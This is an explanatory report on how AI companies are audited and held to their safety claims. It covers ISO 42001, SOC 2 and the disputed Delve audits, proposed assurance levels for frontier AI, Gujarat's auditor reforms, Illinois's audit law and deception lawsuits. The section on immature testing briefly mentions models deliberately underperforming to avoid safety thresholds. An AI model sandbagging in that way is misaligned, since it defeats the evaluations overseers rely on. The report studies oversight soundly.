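The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, which is the people, rules and records a company uses to handle AI risk. According to CEPA, a think tank, the company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. A certificate under the standard does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

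Suppose a company requires staff to test each new chatbot for dangerous medical advice, record the results and get a named manager to approve the release. One chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of tests. The manager notes the figure, accepts the risk in writing and releases the chatbot. An auditor could reasonably find that the management system worked as designed, and the certificate would be accurate even though the chatbot was dangerous. Responsible Care's outside certification had the same limitation.

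AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold the certificate. CEPA reports that they present it as one of their AI safety and security credentials, which makes it sound broader than it is. AWS, Google and Microsoft have certified only parts of their AI operations, so customers need to check whether the certificate covers the product they are buying. The standard covers procedures. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, made a more modest claim that fits that scope, saying such standards gave the company structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy.

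An ISO 42001 certificate also has less legal weight in Europe than a newer standard, because it does not lead regulators to presume that a company complies with the AI Act. Two European standards bodies published the newer standard, for providers of high-risk AI systems, in July 2026. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the matching parts of the Act.

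### Who pays the certifier

ISO and IEC write the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but private certification bodies do the audits and issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies decide whether a certifier is competent, and since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certifiers. The UK Accreditation Service accredited its first ISO 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026, two years after ISO 42001 came out.

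The AI company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body to assess it. Customers rely on the certificate but hire neither the certifier nor the accreditation body. They normally don't see the auditor's findings, so a company that barely passed looks the same to them as one that passed easily.

A certifier paid by the company it certifies has a reason to be lenient. If it fails a client, the client can try another certifier, and future clients may avoid it. Accreditation works against this, because a certifier that loses it has much less to sell. Listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, and those audits can still be useful. But when the client pays, an audit's value depends on what else keeps the auditor honest, such as professional rules, lawsuits and customers who read the report.

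### SOC 2 reports

AI start-ups often need a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report to sell to large companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) oversees these reports. A company lists its security measures, or controls, such as deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves. A licensed accountant tests the controls and gives an opinion. In a Type II report, the accountant judges whether the controls worked over a period, often a few months.

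SOC 2 is not a certification, as the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026). Each examination covers different controls, so the report itself is what matters. Pawlicki says the report should provide the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for these examinations, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most vendors are not accounting firms, so they refer clients to accountants, often at small firms, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026). These referrals can make the conflict of interest much worse. An accountant with 100 unconnected clients who fails one of them might lose 1% of the business. If a single vendor referred all 100, an accountant who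 annoyed that vendor could lose all of it. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns accountants about depending on one vendor for referrals, and about vendors that sell the examination as part of a package and set its price.

In February 2026 Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, complained that some vendors' clients got reports that were identical except for the logos. A month later, an anonymous author accused a vendor called Delve of more serious misconduct.

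### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company reached a valuation of $300 million and claimed more than 1,700 customers. In late December 2025, hundreds of them received an anonymous email that said a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent.

An employee of one of those customers investigated the company with people from other customers. In *Delve*, written under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), the employee accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions itself, supplying fake evidence, and using audit firms that signed whatever they received.

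DeepDelver's company was quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 and got it for $6,000 after threatening to go elsewhere. The price included certification to ISO 27001, a standard for information security, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, the testers would have earned $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company got only an automated scan.

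DeepDelver found that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained a particular stock sentence about security software. This became the most widely repeated figure, but it was repeated as the number of reports that were nearly identical. The sentence comes from the description of the company's systems, which the company is supposed to provide. Sharing a template for that part is careless, but it does not prove that nobody did an audit.

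According to DeepDelver, all 259 leaked Type II reports gave the same test results in the same words, down to a missing verb. Every report recorded that no customer had left during the three months under review, so the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for that period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 590,000. Every report also recorded no significant changes among key staff.

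DeepDelver also found that some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and verdict but still lacked the client's signature, company description and network diagram.

### Delve's response

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied issuing or faking any reports. It said it gives customers a draft to edit, and licensed auditors, whom customers can choose themselves, then test the controls independently and issue the final version. It said reports overlap because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls. DeepDelver had called the pre-written board minutes fake evidence, but Delve described them as templates for customers to adapt.

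Part of this defence could be right, because the leaked reports were drafts and an auditor might have replaced all the boilerplate before signing. But a fixed set of controls explains only why hundreds of companies had the same controls, not why drafts contained the results of tests that, by Delve's own account, the auditors had not yet done.

In a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and said that Delve had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. The company offered free re-audits, dropped some audit firms and stopped all automation involved in the audit process. Kaushik did not admit fraud, but this response is hard to reconcile with the first statement, which had vouched for the audit firms in Delve's network.

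Kaushik also blamed the leak on a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences. In December he had told customers that human error had made the spreadsheet public. Both accounts could be true if somebody deliberately copied a file that Delve had left open, but neither affects whether the audits were sound.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reports leaked | Documented | Kaushik confirmed that a public document had linked to drafts |
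| Reports shared a lot of wording | Documented | Delve accepts that they overlap and calls it normal |
| Drafts contained auditors' conclusions before any review | Alleged, with strong support | DeepDelver published the drafts; Delve says only that auditors decide what goes in the final reports |
| Auditors signed without proper testing | Disputed | DeepDelver says they rubber-stamped the drafts; Delve says they tested independently |
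| Delve supplied fake evidence | Disputed | Both sides agree that it supplied pre-written material, but not on what the material was for |
| Customers broke health privacy or data protection law | Alleged | Depends on what each customer actually did |

Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would settle much of the dispute over the auditors, but SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others with a reason to see them.

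Apart from the SOC 2 reports, DeepDelver counted 81 leaked files for ISO 27001 and none for ISO 42001. The leak does not establish whether Delve ever handled an ISO 42001 certificate. The allegations are still relevant to ISO 42001, because companies get both ISO certificates by paying a private certifier to examine a management system.

### What investors, accountants and courts did

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Hills, in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*, reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment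 in Delve, deleted its posts about the deal and then restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors.

The AICPA responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. Accounting firms already review one another's work, and in May 2026 the AICPA alerted reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 examination is often not enough. If a firm seems risky, reviewers may now compare several examinations, often about five, to check for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If the signed reports matched the leaked drafts, comparing five would have been enough to reveal the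 similarities.

Peer review cannot catch firms that are not enrolled in it. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's supposedly American auditors were Indian firms operating through shell companies. Delve denies this. Pawlicki says unlicensed people who sign fraudulent reports while posing as accountants are breaking state law. State authorities would be responsible for catching them, and it is unclear whether any regulator has investigated Delve.

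At least one lawsuit names Delve, though the claim is about a data breach. Job applicants and workers at Mercor, an AI recruiting company, have accused Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM of negligently failing to protect their personal information. Bloomberg Law's *AI talent recruiter Mercor hit with suit over March data breach* describes the suit as a proposed class action in federal court. LiteLLM, which supplies software to Mercor, had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials through Delve, according to Strike Graph's *The Mercor breach exposed Silicon Valley's fragile AI supply chain*. Strike Graph sells compliance software itself, so it stands to gain from Delve's troubles. The breach does not prove that the credentials were false, because attackers also break into properly audited companies.

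### Bonuses for getting certified

Employees of the certified company can have their own reasons to want an easy audit. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose companies used AI in their core business. Participants described bonuses that depended on company goals such as getting a system certified. Because the checks relied heavily on good faith, staff could earn these bonuses by doing the bare minimum or even by lying. Auditors looked mainly at whether documents existed and less at their quality.

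External auditors, for example in ISO 27001 audits, sometimes discussed compliance with a company before putting anything in the official record. Some of this is ordinary practice, since auditors can misread evidence and a company should be able to correct them. But if nobody records the discussion, an outsider cannot tell whether the company corrected a mistake or negotiated a pass.

The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and only two of the 15 reported financial pressure on auditors to approve a company. Eleven complained of too much reliance on good faith.

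DeepDelver's account includes a candid example of the same incentives. The author's company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. Delve's software then used those policies to answer a potential customer's questions, and described security tests that had never happened. The author's company kept quiet because it wanted the sale.

### The case for certificates

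A company seeking ISO 42001 certification has to decide who is responsible for each AI risk and write down how it will handle that risk. This is useful even if the audit is mediocre, because a company cannot reliably follow or improve a procedure that exists only in somebody's head. McCormack and colleagues cite research on banks that credits ISO 27001 with better risk management and better responses to security incidents.

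Certificates and reports, even bad ones, also give customers specific claims they can ask the company to prove. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies never opened the SOC 2 report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it got stuck in their security reviews. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking which systems the audit covered, when the testing took place and how independent the auditor was. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to pick five to ten of their own controls at random and check that the evidence for them exists.

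Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible accountants who do the work properly. The AICPA has an interest in that being true, but nothing in the Delve affair contradicts it, since the allegations concern one vendor. Nobody has measured how common such practices are elsewhere.

### The five questions

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific enough to be failed? | Yes for procedures, but it sets no level of safety that a model must reach | Yes, for each control, though the company draws up the list |
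| Who can see the evidence? | The certifier | The accountant |
| Who checks, and who pays? | A private certifier, paid by the company | A licensed accountant, paid by the company or through a vendor's package |
| Are the results published? | The certificate is, but normally not the findings | No, but customers can get the full report |
| What follows from failure? | No certificate, and perhaps lost sales | A critical report, and perhaps lost sales |

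SOC 2 does better on the fourth question. The full report shows customers each control, how the accountant tested it and the result. An ISO 42001 certificate has no such detail, so a customer who suspects boilerplate has nothing to compare. Even with SOC 2, a customer typically sees one supplier's report at a time. The repetition that DeepDelver found is visible only to someone with many reports, such as the vendor, the audit firm or its peer reviewers, and outsiders saw it because of a leak.

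A company that fails to get certified pays no fine, and it loses sales only if customers insist on a certificate. Unless those customers also care who issued it, the company has no reason to choose a strict certifier over a cheaper, more lenient one.

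## What a credible audit of an AI company requires

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose audits meant to be trustworthy even when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and want the industry to find other ways to pay for them. Some of them work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal. They also know how little AI companies usually let outsiders see.

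### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can correctly find a model safe and still misjudge the company that made it. Suppose an auditor tests a company's public chatbot and finds it safe. The company may also use a more capable research model internally, with fewer safeguards. It may change the chatbot a week later by connecting it to a new tool or relaxing a filter. The model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but help with it when other software runs it through a long series of steps. And thieves may be able to copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server.

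Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety. An auditor who knows how much computing power the company has, and what the company used it for, may notice a large training run that nobody mentioned. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps the auditor decide how far to trust it.

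The audits would cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an AI system deleting important files; theft of models or data; and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that it covered every incident that involved a frontier system and caused significant harm. The frontier safety laws of California and New York do not cover emotional dependence and similar harms.

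### What each level of assurance lets an auditor conclude

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. Suppose a company says its new model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack and that staff confirmed this before release.

1. At AAL-1 (limited assurance), the auditor can conclude that a short examination turned up no glaring problem. It runs its own tests and reads some internal documents, but largely takes the company's word for the rest, including that customers will get the model it tested.
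2. At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditor can conclude that the company did what it said in the areas examined. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, confirms that the tested and released models match, and interviews staff about whether they followed the release rules. It assumes that its sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret version of the model.
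3. At AAL-3 (high assurance), the auditor can conclude that the claim is very likely true of the whole company. It has full access to models, records and staff over several years, and tracks computing power closely enough to detect major training runs that the company did not disclose. A company could still fool it by tampering with the monitoring equipment.
4. At AAL-4 (very high assurance), the auditor can conclude that the claim would hold even if a rich and determined company were trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice and examine the hardware for tampering. Governments might want this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

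| Level | Length of the audit | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible (forecast of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with prompt investment |

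The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies, such as those that in the past year have built a system no more than three months behind the best.

This is a modest minimum. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 examination an audit at all, and that the two lower levels are unlikely to catch deliberate fraud. Financial auditors have long faced a similar "expectations gap", because the public thinks an audit rules out fraud while the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. The White House Accord's signatories, which have until 31 December to hire an auditor, could buy an AAL-1 examination and truthfully announce that an outsider had audited them. Readers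 would need to know the level to avoid overestimating what the audit had established.

### Access, independence and reporting

For anything beyond a basic examination, auditors need more than a model to test. They may need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, records of release decisions, and a version of the model without its safeguards, which shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

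The independence rules would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, separate auditing from consulting, and make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. An audit firm should also not depend too heavily on one client. Rules elsewhere often set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but a specialist firm might struggle to stay below that because there are so few frontier developers.

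An auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues do not think this rule is enough, because an auditor with a fixed fee may still hope that the client will hire it again. Insurers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues do not say which would work best, because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

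An audit report would state what the auditor examined, what the audit left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations. The company could correct factual errors, but its objections would go on record. Recording them would make it harder for the company to negotiate a pass in private, as was possible in the unrecorded discussions that McCormack and colleagues heard about. If the company published only a summary, the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair.

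Each audit conclusion would also name the model version and safety settings it relied on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if the company materially changed either. Otherwise, a yearly audit of a product that changes every week would be out of date for most of the year.

Someone also has to check the auditors. After Enron collapsed, the United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body might have a second auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access and compare the results. Economists have tested a version of this check on pollution audits.

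### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would be more honest if the factories no longer chose and paid them.

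The system already had strict rules on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost roughly $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

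The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks, and took them again. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
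4. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took unannounced measurements at some plants under the old system, including the actual levels of airborne particles from boilers.

| Share of particle readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
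| Just below the legal limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers measured 59% above it. The audits were also suspiciously similar to one another, as the leaked Delve reports were.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

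About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

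The proportion of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. Honest reports changed their behaviour because severe punishment was likely to follow. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

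Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator a choice. The new rules also require double-checks of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The failure of Gujarat's old audit system is the finding that applies best to AI. Auditors there were certified, rotated and threatened with disqualification, yet false reports were still routine. Several safeguards proposed for AI auditors are similar. They may work better in AI, where a famous client attracts more scrutiny than a dye factory does, but the Gujarat evidence gives no reason to rely on them while the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

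The researchers introduced most of the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show what each one did, and it is harder to say which ones AI needs. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. The experiment therefore gives little support to a law that only fixes the auditor's fee in advance.

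Pollution is also easier to check. An engineer can return to the same pipe ten days later and measure the same chemical against the same legal limit. A second team auditing an AI company could rerun a test on the same version of a model, or confirm that a named manager had approved a release. It would have more trouble confirming that the company's safety culture was sound, because competent auditors could reasonably disagree.

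In the first year Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and only a few specialist evaluators. Choosing at random among three qualified auditors would still prevent a company from picking the most lenient, but all three might want other work from that company. Auditors also need time to learn how a large AI developer operates, so reassigning them every year would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients.

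The experiment lasted only two years, and its authors warn that the engineers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Still, the basic conflict of interest is the same in AI, and a regulator could start a trial by having a second team repeat a random part of each company's audit.

### When the company sets the terms

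Most outside testing of frontier models still takes place by invitation. The company decides what evaluators may see, for how long, and how much of their results they may publish. Evaluators that decline these terms cannot test the model before release.

Brundage and colleagues described the conditions evaluators worked under at the end of 2025. Most had the same access as ordinary users, who can send prompts and read the answers. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Some companies limited the number of prompts or updated the model partway through the evaluation, which made earlier results useless. Companies often declined to promise that they would not train on the evaluators' test questions, and such training would make the questions useless for testing the next model.

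Access has since improved in places, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agreement with four assessors show, but OpenAI set the terms of both. This control can benefit a company even if it makes no threats, because an evaluator that wants to test its next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one.

Invited testing can still be useful. In tests before release, British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review as one of the first AAL-1 audits. In another review, METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. These companies chose to open themselves to criticism, but a company with more to hide could have refused.

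Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

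Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI holds the investigation's findings and most of the relevant messages. A company is entitled to set rules about sensitive information, but an evaluator needs candid answers from its staff. An audit contract could reduce this conflict by stating in advance which employees the auditor may question and what those employees may disclose, so that they don't have to guess how much candour the company will tolerate. Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels for whistleblowers and an independent mediator for disputes over access.

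### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that AI companies backed the bill. The governor signed it in July 2026.

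The audit duty applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Cooley (2026) explains. They must commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, if that is later. The law sets several conditions:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).
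- It may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* described these terms before the bill became law.
- The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini.
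- The auditor's report must describe whether the developer complied and make recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on publishing the reports. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on what happens next. That could indirectly help an auditor, since staff who can report a problem safely are more likely to leave a record of it.

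Lawyers disagree about how much the audit covers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes an audit of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Illinois Act's requirements as a whole. DLA Piper quotes narrower wording from the Act, which has the auditor check compliance with the section on safety frameworks. If the narrower reading is right, an auditor would not have to check whether a company reported its safety incidents on time.

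The required method is also uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that auditors work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The closest is AEF-1, the first standard from a new forum of evaluators. It covers the terms of an evaluation, such as independence, access and disclosure of conflicts of interest, but not how safe a model should be.

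SB 315 gives auditors a legal right to evidence that invited evaluators have to request as a favour. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, as it will for child safety audits under California's SB 1119. Brundage and colleagues consider the rule on fees necessary but insufficient, and Gujarat's experience supports their view. If "reasonably necessary" evidence includes only documents, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedures without testing a model.

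### Trade secrets, cost, scarce auditors and immature tests

The best-developed answers to the practical objections come from Brundage and colleagues, who want the audits to happen, so the answers deserve some scepticism.

Auditors might leak trade secrets or carry ideas from one client to its competitor. Companies already manage this risk during mergers by letting selected outsiders read confidential files in a "clean room" and keeping those people away from commercial decisions. AI developers could make auditors work on company premises and divide the job so that few people see everything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems outside normal use.

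These precautions look adequate for AAL-1 and probably for AAL-2, which rely on tests, documents and interviews. AAL-3 is harder to secure because auditors would need access to the model weights, and each person with access is another target for thieves. Secrecy is therefore a reason to delay the most intrusive audits, but companies can't use it to justify refusing basic ones.

Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that SB 315 covers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, plus staff time. For a small start-up, even $300,000 could be a reason not to launch a product, which justifies a revenue threshold.

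Auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI at the start of 2026, with perhaps 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and 21 to 50 at METR. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to judge. A law that demands more audits than independent assessors can do well will encourage quick, shallow ones.

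But there are few companies to audit, and the lower assurance levels do not need many auditors. Security firms, accountants and university researchers could do parts of the work under a lead auditor. In Gujarat, auditors offered more capacity than the new system needed, partly because it paid better than the old one. Illinois has also allowed about eighteen months between signing the law and the first audit year. The shortage of auditors still rules out auditing every developer at AAL-3 any time soon.

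The most serious objection to such audits is that methods for testing AI models are still immature. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or may perform worse on purpose to avoid triggering a safety threshold. If testers fail to make it do something dangerous, better testers might still succeed. No auditor can honestly certify a frontier model as safe on such evidence. Pressure for a simple pass or fail would worsen the problem because companies would train their models to pass.

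Much of an audit can be done without measuring how dangerous a model is. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it described, left out bad results, released the same model it tested, and restricted access to the weights. These are ordinary questions about records, computers and people. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all faced disputes about whether they followed their own rules. But many companies' promises are too vague to verify, which Brundage and colleagues give as one reason evaluators have mostly measured models instead of checking companies' claims.

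## Making public safety promises enforceable

An audit can show that a company broke a safety promise, but any penalty has to come from a law or a contract. Laws against deceiving consumers are the easiest to use, because they cover even voluntary statements a company makes about itself.

### When a false safety claim is illegal

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives consumers if it makes a claim, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Companies also need evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so an unsupported claim can break the law even if it turns out to be true.

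The FTC applied this test to two AI companies in 2025. accessiBe said its AI tool could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a standard for making sites usable by disabled people. The FTC alleged this was false, and accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said it was only 53% accurate when tested on general text. Workado paid nothing and agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order. The order is therefore enforceable even if the company made the original claim voluntarily.

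accessiBe's claim was easy to attack because it named a standard with written criteria. "We take safety seriously" contains no fact that a test could contradict, and courts dismiss such boasts as puffery. Nor does a promise about the future become deceptive just because the company later breaks it. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or went on advertising it after giving it up. A pledge to a government may also fail the test because no customer relied on it. California's SB 53 partly closes these gaps by forbidding large frontier developers to make false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

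State attorneys general are testing how far deception law reaches. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices act. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs blames "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" for several kinds of harm. Eight more states sued on 14 October. They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading users about the adequacy of its safety testing. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

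"Adequate" is a matter of judgment, so the states' case will be much stronger if they find specific statements that OpenAI's own records contradict.

### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

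The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice that breaks another law can also count as unfair competition. The nonprofits argue that the companies violate California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

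The complaint in this case relies less on broken safety promises than on the companies' warnings, such as Elon Musk's 2023 remark that AI could destroy civilisation. Unfortunately, this means a company that describes its risks candidly gives plaintiffs more to quote than one that keeps quiet.

The order would also apply to a company that had kept every pledge it signed. The judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. A suit claiming that one company had lied about following one published commitment would probably be easier to win, but it would achieve much less than the plaintiffs want.

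### Purchase contracts that require proof

Customers can use contracts to make a vendor's promises enforceable without waiting for a prosecutor. Suppose a hospital is buying an AI tool that drafts patients' notes, and the vendor calls it "independently validated". The hospital could require the full test report for the exact version it is buying, notice of any major update, and the right to have its own tester check the tool. It could also hold back a fifth of the price until the report arrives, and require the vendor to cover the hospital's losses if the claim proves false. A school district buying a chatbot could ask for the full child safety audit under SB 1119, although the public will see only a summary.

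In Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, Dave Garland, who runs the investment arm of the National Association of Realtors, asks vendors who say their system is well validated whether they will underwrite the risk. He considers the validation meaningless if the user bears all the liability. He also objects to vendors who rely on the credibility of the model inside their product. Even if a developer has tested its model thoroughly, that does not show that another company's lease-analysis software uses it safely.

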